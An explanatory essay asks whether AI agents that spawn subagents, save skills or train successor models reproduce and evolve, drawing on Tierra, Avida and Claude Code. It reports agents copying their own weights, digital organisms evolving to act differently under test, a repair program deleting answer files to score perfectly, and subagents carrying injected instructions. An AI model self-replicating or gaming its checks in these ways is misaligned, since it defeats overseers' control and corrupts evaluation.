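# AI agents that spawn subagents and train successor models as a form of reproduction

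## What would it mean for an AI system to reproduce?

AI agents are programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks. Some of them can start other agents, edit their own code, copy the files they run on, or train new models. Researchers in artificial life and AI safety have begun to ask whether any of this is reproduction as biologists understand it, and whether the resulting systems can evolve.

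A coding agent asked for a README, the file that introduces a software project to newcomers, might write instructions for a small helper, run it, and save it once it works. If the saved helper fails on another project because it looks for files in the wrong place, the agent can change it and keep the new version. *AgentFactory* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works roughly like this. In its demonstration, the README helper went through three versions without anyone editing it by hand. The first had one project's details fixed in its code. The second used a language model to work out the file location, but fell back on a fixed address when that failed. In the third, the main agent replaced this method with a search for text patterns.

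Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, averaged 2,971 output tokens (fragments of words) per task on a second batch of 15 tasks when it was in charge and could use helpers kept from the first batch. An agent that solved every task from scratch averaged 7,022, although the comparison leaves out the tokens that the helpers themselves used. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also allows helpers to be kept, with a person more closely involved. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a user can ask Claude to write a helper's file, check it and keep it for other projects. If someone edits the file, Claude hands its next task to the edited version.

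The later helper descends from the earlier one, resembles it, and differs from it in a way that determined whether it worked. But the helper did not copy itself, and all the versions used the same language model. Deciding what reproduced here, if anything did, requires considering the parts of the system separately.

### Models, agents and what surrounds them

The core of such a system is a *model*, in this case a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The numerical strengths of these connections are the model's *weights*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights based on examples. Once training ends, the weights fix how the model responds. They are stored in files, which some developers publish for anyone to download, making the model "open-weight".

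*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on new data, such as a large collection of radiological images. It changes the model's existing weights somewhat. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student takes on the teacher's behaviour but may have quite different weights. Distillation can require little data. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. A *successor model* is one that an earlier model, or an agent running on it, has trained in whole or in part.

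On its own, a model turns an input into an output and stops. An *agent* is a model run in a loop, which *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) describes as follows. The model reads its *context*, which holds its instructions, the task and the record of work so far. It then calls a tool, such as a web search or a command line. The software adds the model's response, the tool call and the result to the context. The model reads the longer context and acts again, until it gives a final answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists delegating tasks to other agents as one of the things an agent may do in this loop.

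The *scaffold* is everything around the model that turns it into an agent: the code that runs the loop, the tools, and the *system prompt*, a standing text that goes in front of every call to the model. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve both their weights and their scaffold, also separates the weights from the fixed code and text. This distinction matters for inheritance because two agents with the same weights can behave differently if one has better instructions, and changing the instructions doesn't change the weights.

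A *subagent* is an agent that another agent, its parent, starts with a task and instructions. It works in its own context, which the parent neither reads nor writes, and returns only its result. In Claude Code, a subagent runs on its parent's model by default and has most of its parent's tools, but it gets its own system prompt.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for evolution comes from biology. In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity). As long as all three hold, the population will evolve. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's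 summary perhaps the most commonly cited.

One of Lewontin's examples involves no organisms. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, so the mixture soon held several versions of the molecule, which is variation. Copies of a mutant carried the same mutation, which is heredity, and the experimenters could grow pure cultures of the mutant. One mutant tolerated a chemical that interferes with copying. When that chemical was present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, which is a difference in reproductive success. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so a type has a fitness only in a particular environment.

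Lewontin's principles require no particular mechanism of inheritance, and he expressly allowed for cultural inheritance alongside genes. A system prompt, a piece of code or a set of weights could therefore be what passes from parent to offspring. The principles also don't require competition for scarce resources. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster will still come to make up most of the population. The principles do require *heritable variation*, meaning differences among parents that reappear in their offspring. Lewontin's 1985 restatement, reprinted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, describes the three conditions as necessary as well as sufficient.

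A lineage of AI systems can change a great deal without selection. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that differed only in their system prompts. In one version, they removed two agents at random each round. To replace each one, a language model rewrote the prompt of another randomly chosen agent. The prompts varied and descended from one another, but their content did not affect which ones spread. Any trend in such a population comes from chance, which biologists call *drift*, or from a bias in the model that rewrites the prompts. An experiment needs a comparison group of this kind to distinguish these effects from selection.

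### Evolution without replication, and the reverse

A city can use a *genetic algorithm* to improve its bus timetable. The program starts with, say, a hundred candidate timetables and scores each by how long passengers would wait. It discards the worst and copies the best with small random changes, such as moving the 8:05 to 8:10 or adding a bus to a route. After many rounds, the timetables are much better. The population has evolved by Lewontin's conditions, since the timetables varied, resembled their predecessors, and left different numbers of descendants. But an outside program did all the copying, not the timetables themselves. Hintze (2026) uses this case in *Self-Replicating Language Models* to distinguish improvement under selection from replication.

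The opposite case is an agent that copies its own weight file to a second computer and starts the copy. The copy can do whatever the original could, including make further copies. But its weights are identical to the original's, and they would still be identical after a thousand generations of copying. Hintze concludes that an agent that replicates only in this way does not evolve.

That conclusion holds for a single line of copies from a single model. If several different models copied themselves side by side, the fastest would come to outnumber the rest, as the faster strain of bacteria does in the broth. Selection would then eliminate the initial variety and stop. Exact copying does have heredity, because a change to one weight passes to every later copy, but it produces no new differences.

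Reproduction in the biological sense requires both of the capacities that these cases have separately. Parents must produce offspring that can also reproduce, and differences among parents must reappear in their offspring. Hintze defines *fitness* as the average number of offspring that can reproduce, because sterile offspring cannot continue a *lineage*, a line of systems linked as parent and offspring. A subagent that cannot start other subagents therefore adds nothing to its parent's fitness, even if its work is useful.

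### A description used twice

How could a machine make another machine as complicated as itself? The mathematician John von Neumann worked out an answer in the late 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA. His machine has three working parts and a tape. Part A builds whatever machine a tape describes. Part B copies tapes. Part C switches the other two on and off. The tape carries a coded description of A, B and C together. Reproduction then takes four steps:

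1. C starts B, which copies the tape without acting on anything written there.
2. C starts A, which reads the tape as building instructions and assembles a new A, B and C from loose parts.
3. C attaches the spare tape to the new machine.
4. C releases the new machine, which now has everything it needs to do the same.

The machine has to copy its tape without interpreting it, as well as build from it, because the offspring needs a tape too. If the tape served only as building instructions, they would have to include a description of the tape, which would need a description of itself, without end. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, credits the tape's dual use with avoiding this regress. Von Neumann's plan also works in detail. Pesavento's *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes a complete design in a grid of simple cells, in which the machine reads its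 tape once to copy it and once to build from it.

The tape also makes heritable mutations possible. Von Neumann imagined adding a fourth part, D, which does some job unrelated to reproduction, and including its description on the tape. A random change in the description of D produces offspring that have an altered D but can still reproduce and pass on the change. A random change in the description of A, B or C will most likely leave the offspring sterile. If D itself is damaged but the tape is intact, the offspring don't inherit the damage. Von Neumann included heritable mutation in his definition of self-reproduction, partly to exclude growing crystals, which make more of themselves but aren't usually considered self-reproducing.

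The scheme also applies to software. In Hintze's experiments, a single string is both the program that trains a small offspring model and the text that model learns to repeat. The README helper's file also has two uses, since the computer runs it and the main agent edits it into the next version. But the equivalents of B and C belong to the main agent, so the helper has no part in making its successor and is closer to the bus timetable than to von Neumann's machine.

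### Dependence on machines that others made

One might object that a language model cannot reproduce *itself* because it needs chips, electricity and software that it did not make. A well-known definition of life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", and a model in a data centre hardly sustains itself.

Hintze replies that no known organism would pass so strict a test, because all organisms depend on something outside themselves to reproduce. A virus relies on its host for building blocks, metabolism and copying machinery. Humans need a mate, and food containing amino acids that their bodies cannot make. Even von Neumann's machine depends on a supply of parts and on the rules of the space it operates in.

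Dependence on outside help does not in general rule out reproduction, but not every case qualifies. Von Neumann warned against choosing parts that are too large, because assembling parts that already have the abilities of living organisms explains nothing. A cloud service that starts a complete agent on a single command comes close to being such a part. An agent that sends the command contributes little beyond the request unless it also supplies something that shapes the new agent, such as instructions, code or training data.

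What the environment does also matters. A host cell provides a virus with machinery but does not determine what the next virus will look like. Hintze applied the same rule to the software environment for the experiments, which treats every model alike, never inspects the string a model inherits and never determines what its offspring will be. The timetable program, by contrast, does the copying, varying and choosing itself. Human control over which variants survive does not rule out reproduction, since farm animals reproduce even though people choose which of them breed. An AI system could therefore reproduce in the full sense either under such control (the *breeder scenario*) or with the environment determining what persists (the *ecosystem scenario*).

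### Five routes from parent to offspring

AI systems can give rise to other AI systems in several ways, which differ in what passes down and in what introduces the differences.

| Route | What the offspring inherits | Where the variation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | The weights, exactly | Nowhere, unless something alters the file |
| Spawning subagents | In Claude Code, by default the parent's model and most of its tools, but not its system prompt or context | The instructions, tools and model that the parent or a person chooses for the subagent |
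| Rewriting prompts | The text of the parent's system prompt, in altered form | A language model that rewrites the text |
| Rewriting code | The code of the parent version, apart from the edits | Edits by a language model, often after a failed run |
| Training an offspring | Starting weights in fine-tuning; behaviour and part of the parent's knowledge in distillation | The choice of training data, and chance in sampling the parent's outputs and in training |

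An agent can combine these routes, for example by copying its weights, fine-tuning the copy and giving it a new system prompt. The three changes would then reach later generations through different channels.

The *mutation operator* is whatever produces the changed versions. In Spiegelman's mixture it was an enzyme that made mistakes. When prompts and code are rewritten, it is a language model, which can work with varying amounts of feedback. Pilgrim and colleagues told their model only to rewrite a prompt "with variation" and gave it no information about how the prompt had performed. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the main agent reads the record of a failed run and edits the helper to fix the fault. This is *directed variation*, a change made because it should help, and it has no close counterpart in genetic mutation. Lewontin's principles don't restrict where differences come from, so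 a lineage that varies by design can still evolve by natural selection, as long as the differences pass to the offspring and affect how many offspring there are.

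## What did the self-copying programs of Tierra and Avida show?

Researchers had populations of reproducing software long before language models could write code. In the early 1990s, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Avida, a later system that biologists still use, works similarly. The programs in both systems do their own copying, unlike the timetables in a genetic algorithm. Their changes come from random errors, whereas the agent that repaired its README helper could choose what to change.

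### How a program copied itself in Tierra

Tierra's programs shared a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) calls this memory the "soup". Each program could write only in its own block, but it could read and run the instructions in any other program's block. An operating system gave each program a small slice of processing time in turn.

Ray designed the programming language so that programs could survive random changes. In ordinary machine code, almost any such change breaks the program. Tierra's language had only 32 instructions, and none of them contained a number. Its jump instruction came with a short pattern of 0s and 1s instead of the exact address an ordinary program would give, and the program continued from the nearest place that held the opposite pattern. Ray took the idea from proteins, which bind to one another where their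 surfaces fit.

The first program, the *ancestor*, was 80 instructions long. Ray wrote it by hand, and it could do nothing except reproduce:

1. It searched for the patterns that marked its beginning and its end, and subtracted one address from the other to get its own length.
2. It requested a free block of memory of that length.
3. It ran its copying routine, which moved its instructions into the new block one at a time.
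4. It executed a "divide" instruction, which made the copy a separate program and ended the parent's right to write there.
5. It returned to step 2 and began the next copy.

The 80 instructions of Tierra's ancestor program served both as the working machine and as the text to copy, whereas von Neumann's machine carried its description on a separate tape. The ancestor executed 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one.

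Tierra introduced errors in three ways. It flipped a random bit in the soup about once every 10,000 instructions executed. It also flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. Instructions also occasionally gave slightly wrong results, such as adding two instead of one.

A single ancestor and its descendants, some 375 programs in all, filled 80% of the soup after about 400,000 executed instructions. A routine called the *reaper* then began to delete programs to free space. It kept them in a queue, with newborn programs at the bottom, and always deleted the one at the top. Programs that caused errors moved up, so the reaper tended to delete old and faulty programs first. Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that without the reaper there would have been no room for new creatures to be born.

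### Parasites that nobody wrote

Tierra's best-known result can start with a change to one bit. The pattern 1100 marked the start of the ancestor's copying routine, and 1110 marked the end of the whole program. A mutation in the third digit turned 1100 into 1110. A program with this mutation stopped measuring itself too early, so it copied only its first 45 instructions, and its offspring had no copying routine.

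The offspring could not reproduce alone. But its search for a copying routine extended a few hundred instructions in each direction and often reached a neighbour's, which the offspring then ran to copy itself. It had little more than half as much to copy as full-length programs did, so it competed well against them. Ray called such programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions.

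When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a host to use its copying routine. Their failed searches counted as errors, which moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced for a while and then died out. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame this resistance, but 14 other parasites of the same length failed when Ray tested them against the same host.

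Another host, which differed from the ancestor in 19 instructions, took over the parasites' processing time. When a parasite ran this host's copying routine, the routine kept control. It replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with the host's own, so the processor made copies of the host from then on. Ray called these hosts hyper-parasites. They drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. In that population, programs evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Programs of 27 instructions then invaded by sitting between two such neighbours and capturing the processing time that passed between them.

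Ray designed none of these relationships, but his rules made them possible. Parasites could exist only because programs could run one another's code. Ray also controlled whether short or long programs got more processing time per instruction. Parasites proliferated when this setting favoured short programs, and in one run that favoured long ones, programs grew beyond 23,000 instructions. Ray set the conditions of selection but did not score the programs. He saw the absence of scoring as a consequence of self-copying. A genetic algorithm copies the candidates itself, so its designer has to specify which ones to copy. In Tierra, a program's success depended on its own code and on the other programs around it.

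Two of Ray's populations died out after long runs. Their programs had grown about ten times longer while the mutation rate stayed the same, which reduced their *copy fidelity*, the share of offspring that are exact copies of their parent. At Ray's usual rates, a program of 80 instructions had a 3 to 8% chance of a copying error, while one of 1,000 instructions had a chance of roughly 33 to 63%. Eventually the few programs that could still reproduce had only sterile offspring.

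Researchers disagree about how far evolution in Tierra could have gone. Ray considered a system alive if it replicated itself and could evolve without a fixed limit, and he said his programs did both. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* concludes that they did not meet his definition.

### Building a complex function in Avida

Tierra's programs mostly became better at copying or at using one another. Avida lets researchers test whether random errors and selection can also produce a complicated ability that has nothing to do with copying. Each Avida organism has its own memory and virtual processor and occupies one cell of a grid. It cannot access its neighbours' code, so parasites like Tierra's cannot arise. Researchers who want parasites must add them as a separate type. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that free-living organisms cannot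 evolve into them. Avida also has no reaper queue like Tierra's. A newborn organism goes into a nearby cell and replaces any organism already there.

The other difference is that organisms can gain processing time. Avida supplies them with numbers, and an organism that outputs the correct result of a logic operation on them runs faster and can reproduce sooner.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used this system to study EQU, the hardest of nine such operations. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The language's only logic instruction was "nand", which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five nands, plus other instructions to move the numbers to the right places. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's speed by 32, while the simplest operations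 multiplied it by 2.

Each population began with 3,600 identical organisms of 50 instructions, which could copy themselves but performed no logic operations. An ancestor's offspring carried 0.225 mutations on average, and each run lasted long enough for almost 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine logic operations earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU did, even though the populations rewarded only for EQU produced more distinct programs (21.5 million on average, against 12.2 million).

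Lenski and colleagues then removed the reward for one or two of the simpler operations at a time, in 36 combinations. EQU evolved in 124 of 360 populations, or 34%, and at least once under every combination. Evolution therefore needed some simpler operations to build on, but no particular one was essential.

The team could also trace every mutation in a lineage. In the population they studied most closely, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. It differed from its parent by one mutation. The mutation just before that had cut fitness by more than half because it disabled a simpler operation. When the researchers reversed this harmful mutation, the organism could no longer perform EQU. Three of the 23 successful lineages depended on a harmful mutation like this immediately before the one that produced EQU.

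A critic could say that the researchers rigged the result by rewarding the intermediate steps. Lenski and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. Their reply is a good answer to doubts about whether complex features can evolve, but it also means that people decided which abilities to reward. Avida's organisms reproduced themselves while researchers set some of the selection criteria, so the experiment falls between the breeder scenario and the ecosystem scenario.

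### Why selection reduced mutation

The EQU study used a fixed mutation rate, but Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) let the rate evolve in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*. They first ran Avida populations at 15 fixed rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation, for about 15,000 generations. Populations with about 4.6 mutations per 100-instruction genome reached the highest fitness. In further runs, offspring inherited their parent's mutation rate with small random changes.

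The evolving mutation rates ended far below the best rate of 4.6, whether they began at 10 or at 0.001. Populations that began at 10 passed through the best rate on the way down. In the long run, populations with evolving rates were much less fit than those held at the best rate. On a scale where each unit is a factor of ten, average final fitness was 14.45 at the best fixed rate, 4.61 where evolving rates had started high, and 1.23 where they had started low.

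Clune and colleagues then pitted organisms that mutated at the best rate against otherwise identical ones that did not mutate. The non-mutating organisms eliminated the others in all 50 runs, within 40 generations. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a lineage that mutates less has fitter offspring straight away. The rare improvements that would justify a higher rate usually come too late to offset this advantage.

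How late the benefit comes depends on what lies between the current program and a better one. If every small change on the way is an improvement, a mutating lineage benefits soon. If the intermediate versions are worse, the lineage has to cross what biologists call a "valley". The team tested this with a simplified version of Avida in which fitness depended only on how many times one instruction appeared. With no valley or a narrow one, mutation rates evolved to nearly the best value. As the valleys widened, the best rate rose but the evolved rates fell. This process reinforces itself, because a lineage that mutates less takes even longer to cross a valley.

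Selection can therefore favour exact copying even when this stops a lineage from improving. Hintze applies the argument to language models, which, unlike any organism, can lower their own mutation rate to zero.

### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria, one of Lenski's co-authors, once tried to prevent Avida organisms from getting faster at reproducing, so that he could study how they withstood mutations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, recounts the attempt. Ofria had the system pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent.

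Replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs were as random as those outside the test. This helped, but replication rates continued to rise. Some organisms now used the random inputs to perform the speed-increasing tasks only part of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by replacing the separate test with a system that tracked replication rates along each lineage in the main population and removed any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors.

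The account shows that software can come to behave differently under test without understanding testing. Mutation produced organisms that responded to the inputs in many ways. The test removed the fast ones it could detect, and the fast ones it missed multiplied. Because the account is a recollection without counts or a comparison group, it doesn't show how often such behavior evolves.

Lehman and colleagues describe a similar failure in GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, GenProg scored each candidate repair by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate a perfect score.

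### Self-copying from random code

Every lineage in Tierra and Avida began with a human-written program. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) investigated whether self-copying could begin without one. Their simulation started with 131,072 strings of 64 random characters. A few characters were commands in a very simple programming language, and the rest did nothing. In each round, the software joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite either half, and then separated the halves. The software did not score the strings or select among them.

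In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying strings took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The measure used to detect takeovers rises when many strings share the same structure, so the 40% excludes any replicators that appeared and then vanished. Many probably vanished, since a single working replicator planted in a random soup took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs.

Replicators already present in the initial random strings seem not to explain most takeovers. When the team stopped runs without a planted replicator after 128 rounds, replicators had taken over in only 3 of 1,000. Random mutation was not necessary either. With no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, replicators still took over in about half the runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that replicators arose mainly because the programs rewrote themselves and one another. This rewriting produced variation, but nothing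 steered it towards replication.

Whether replicators arose depended on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single character can copy itself, they took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. They also arose in the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor, where later and more robust types replaced earlier ones. They never arose in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the team could write was 60 characters long. A variant of the language allowed one of 25 characters, but the soup still remained almost random after billions of program runs. When the team planted a replicator in either version, however, it often took over quickly. The researchers suspect that replicators are unlikely to arise by chance in languages where the shortest possible one is long, though they doubt that length is the only factor.

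### What carries over to AI agents

These experiments show that software can reproduce in the full biological sense, with inherited differences that affect how many offspring a program leaves. They are weaker evidence of how AI agents would evolve, because agents differ from these programs in at least three ways.

The first difference between Avida's programs and AI agents is the source of variation. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes how Avida replaces a miscopied instruction with another chosen at random. A language model that rewrites code can change several parts at once so that they work together. It might cross a fitness valley that stopped Clune's populations in one step. The case for low mutation rates also assumes that most changes that have an effect are harmful, which may not be true of changes chosen by a capable model.

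Language models are also much larger than these programs. Tierra's ancestor takes up 80 bytes, and Ray's laptop could execute enough instructions in an hour for more than 14,000 copies. Hintze's experiments with a real language model used one of the smallest available, which has about 600 million weights. Copying such a file takes little computation, but training a new model for every generation takes a lot, so experiments of that kind cannot come close to the thousands of generations in Avida. A working language model is unlikely to appear by chance in a soup of random code, so any lineage of them would start from something that people had built.

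Finally, the programs in Tierra and Avida could run only inside a simulated computer. Ray warned against evolving programs in the machine code of real computers, because they could become viruses that keep changing and are hard to eradicate. He wrote that programs inside a simulated computer were no more dangerous than the text in a word processor's file. But AI agents use tools that can run commands on real computers and send requests over the internet.

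Ray's parasites are still a useful precedent because they show that a program's ability to reproduce can depend on what it can access. The 45-instruction parasite could not reproduce alone, but it multiplied quickly among hosts whose copying code it could run. Most AI agents also cannot build another agent by themselves, but many run on platforms that will start one on request.

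## Is spawning a subagent a form of reproduction?

Whether an agent reproduces when it has its platform start a subagent depends on what the agent contributes to the subagent and whether anything from the subagent outlasts its task.

### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code why a project's login tests fail. Claude could search the logs itself, or it could hand the search to a subagent. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a delegation works like this:

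1. Claude compares the job with short descriptions of the available subagents and picks one. Some come with the product, and others are files that the user or Claude wrote earlier.
2. Claude writes a task message, such as "Find out why the login tests fail". It can also choose a different model, for example a cheaper one.
3. Claude Code assembles the subagent's context from the subagent's own system prompt, the task message and, in most cases, the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the state of its code.
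4. The subagent works in its own loop, without a few of Claude's tools. It cannot put questions to the user, for instance.
5. The subagent returns a report. Claude Code scans it for text that imitates system messages, because the subagent may have read a file with instructions aimed at Claude.
6. The run ends. Its transcript stays on disk for 30 days by default, and Claude can usually resume it, but the next delegation creates a new subagent.

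By default, the subagent inherits Claude's model, tools and permission settings. It doesn't receive the conversation, the files Claude has read or the notes Claude keeps between sessions. Delegating copies no weights, since both agents send requests to the same model, only with different text. If Claude picks another model for the subagent, the two don't even share weights.

A *fork* is a subagent that inherits its parent's system prompt, tools, model and entire conversation, so at first only its task is different.

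Costa (2026), in *AgentSpawn*, proposes a design between these two, in which the parent passes on a selected part of its memory. The parent monitors five signs of difficulty, such as the number of failing tests and how full its context is. When their weighted sum exceeds 0.7, it starts a specialist for whichever problem is greatest. It then scores each item in its memory for relevance to the child's task:

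relevance = 0.3 × keywords + 0.3 × code links + 0.2 × recency + 0.2 × similarity in meaning

Each term measures one aspect of how well an item fits the task, and the child receives the items that score above 0.5. It also receives narrower versions of relevant *skills*, which in this design are reusable prompts. For example, a general prompt for writing tests might become a prompt for testing one function with empty inputs. If the narrower version works well, the parent can add it to its own library, so the change can outlast the child that first used it.

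Costa reports that AgentSpawn completed 34% more tasks than systems with fixed teams or workflows, and that selecting memories cut memory use by 42%. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, completion reportedly fell by 12% without skill inheritance but by only 2% without memory selection. But the paper's conclusion lists building a prototype and testing it on SWE-bench as future work. The figures also conflict, because Costa gives gains of 74 to 97% over a single agent on the three sets of tasks but an overall rise from 45% to 67%, which is a gain of 49%. AgentSpawn is useful as a detailed design, but its numbers are not good evidence that inheritance helps.

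### Does the parent make a new individual?

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith starts from three criteria for reproduction: a new individual comes into existence, specific existing individuals are mainly responsible for it, and it is broadly of the same kind as they are. The criteria distinguish reproduction from growth, from arising without parents, and from making waste or artifacts.

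A subagent seems to meet all three. It has its own context and runs separately, it exists because another agent asked for it, and it is also a language model in a loop with tools. The obvious objection is that the platform does nearly all the work. In *Individuals* (2018), a later summary of his account, Godfrey-Smith allows for this by dividing reproducers into three types:

- *Simple reproducers*, such as cells, contain their own machinery for reproducing.
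- *Scaffolded reproducers*, such as viruses and genes, depend on machinery outside themselves.
- *Collective reproducers*, such as animals, consist of smaller things that can reproduce.

A subagent could be a scaffolded reproducer, but it is not a simple one, because Claude Code assembles its context and a company's servers run its model.

The fact that only text passes from parent to child does not rule out reproduction. Godfrey-Smith points out that a retrovirus contributes no matter to its offspring. It determines only the structure of the new virus, and the infected cell makes all of it. In a set of reviews of the book (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a more extreme case, in which a computer reads and combines a couple's genomes and uses them to specify the DNA of a baby called Hal. Godfrey-Smith accepted that Hal was their offspring and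 that structure can pass through a computer, but he denied that this makes inheritance in general a transmission of information.

A more serious doubt is whether the parent makes anything new. Godfrey-Smith raises this doubt about prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold in the same way. He considers them a very dubious case of reproduction because a prion reshapes a protein that already exists. Similarly, the model was available before Claude sent its request, and the request only directs it to a task. One can reply that the new individual is the agent, not the model, since no agent with that context existed before. This reply works well for a fork, which takes its whole context from its parent. It is weaker for a ready-made subagent whose system prompt came from Anthropic or the user, because the parent then supplies little more than a task message.

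### Body cell or offspring?

A skin cell has a parent cell, resembles it and does useful work, but no future person will descend from it. Godfrey-Smith calls such cells partly "de-Darwinized". They still vary, divide and pass on their traits, but one cell's advantage over another has little long-term effect outside the *germ line*, which produces eggs and sperm.

An ordinary subagent is in a similar position. It leaves no descendants, whether it finds the bug in a minute or never finds it. Dennett adds that the difference in fitness between germ cells and body cells comes from their location rather than their qualities. Claude Code's limit on nesting works the same way. By default, a subagent on the second layer below the main conversation can start others, while one on the third layer with identical instructions cannot.

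This argument treats the whole session, meaning the main agent with all its subagents, as the organism. Godfrey-Smith judges collective reproducers by three features, each of which can be present to some degree:

- *Bottleneck:* the life cycle narrows to a small starting point, such as a fertilised egg, so a small change there can affect everything that develops from it. A new session also starts small, with standing instructions, saved subagent files and notes.
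- *Germ line:* only some parts can give rise to a new whole. Saved files can influence later sessions, while the context of a finished subagent normally doesn't.
- *Integration:* the parts depend on one another and divide the work. The main agent assigns the tasks and combines the reports.

A session would do fairly well on all three of Godfrey-Smith's features, but it fails a more basic test because a person usually opens the next session. Godfrey-Smith also meant these features only for collectives whose parts can reproduce. Skin cells meet that condition because they can divide, but a subagent that cannot start other subagents does not.

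A subagent could count as offspring even if it never has offspring of its own, just as a worker bee is the queen's daughter even if she never has young. The body-cell argument is therefore a better argument against a lineage than against reproduction. Delegation can produce a new individual without producing a lineage for natural selection to act on.

### Subagents that start subagents

Delegation can continue for further generations if subagents can delegate too. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), each subagent has the same tools as its parent and can likewise start subagents, so one that encounters a complicated item can write a script that starts "grandchildren". *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes training a model to delegate to new instances of itself, including when to delegate and how to word the tasks.

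Developers usually limit how many generations of subagents an agent can produce. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents and 20 running at once. Users can raise both limits, and there is no cap on the total over a session. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that OpenAI's Codex CLI also has a maximum depth, at which it disables the tools for starting agents.

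*LCM* (2026) explains one reason for such limits. An agent may pass its entire task to a subagent with an identical prompt, which may do the same, and so on indefinitely. This lineage has perfect heredity, but no agent in it does any work. LCM prevents this without a fixed depth limit by requiring each nested delegation to hand over only part of the parent's responsibility, so the chain must eventually stop.

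Instructions can change as they pass down a tree of subagents. If Claude tells a subagent to ignore one folder, the subagent may not repeat this to its own subagents. But differences have little time to accumulate over three generations, and the whole tree normally ends with the task, so a later lineage can build on it only if something from the tree survives.

### Saved subagents and skills

Several systems from 2026 save procedures that worked. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) uses "skill" for any reusable procedure that an agent can call later. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) describes a skill as typically a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts. People or agents can revise the skill after using it.

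AgentFactory, the system by Zhang and colleagues that produced the README helper, saves each helper as a Python script with a file explaining how to use it. When a similar task comes up, the main agent looks through the saved helpers and runs a promising one. If the helper fails, the main agent repairs it, tests the repair in a separate workspace, and saves the repaired version once the task succeeds. The main agent's operations for creating, running and modifying helpers never change.

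Saving code led to lower output token counts than saving written lessons. With Claude Opus 4.6 in charge, an agent that kept notes on past tasks averaged 6,210 output tokens per task on the second batch, more than twice AgentFactory's average. With Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, the note-keeping agent averaged 8,223 and AgentFactory 3,862. These figures again leave out the helpers' own tokens. The second batch also consisted of close variants of the first, with Snake in place of Tetris and Ethereum prices in place of Bitcoin prices, so the experiment tested reuse on the kind of tasks where saved code should help most.

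Saving a helper doesn't by itself make it reproduce. Each repair of the README helper modified the saved version, which is closer to metamorphosis than to reproduction. Godfrey-Smith excludes metamorphosis from reproduction because one individual can become only one other. Without multiplication, fitness can differ only while the population shrinks. Notes that a subagent keeps for its successors are a similar case. Claude Code can give a subagent a memory folder and load the start of its main file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, at each new run. The subagent can revise these notes, but there is still only one set of them.

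Skill libraries can also involve selection without copying. *Selm* (2026) describes a library in which the system can add, edit and delete skills and vote their confidence scores up or down. Some skills last longer than others, but a new skill doesn't have to descend from a successful old one.

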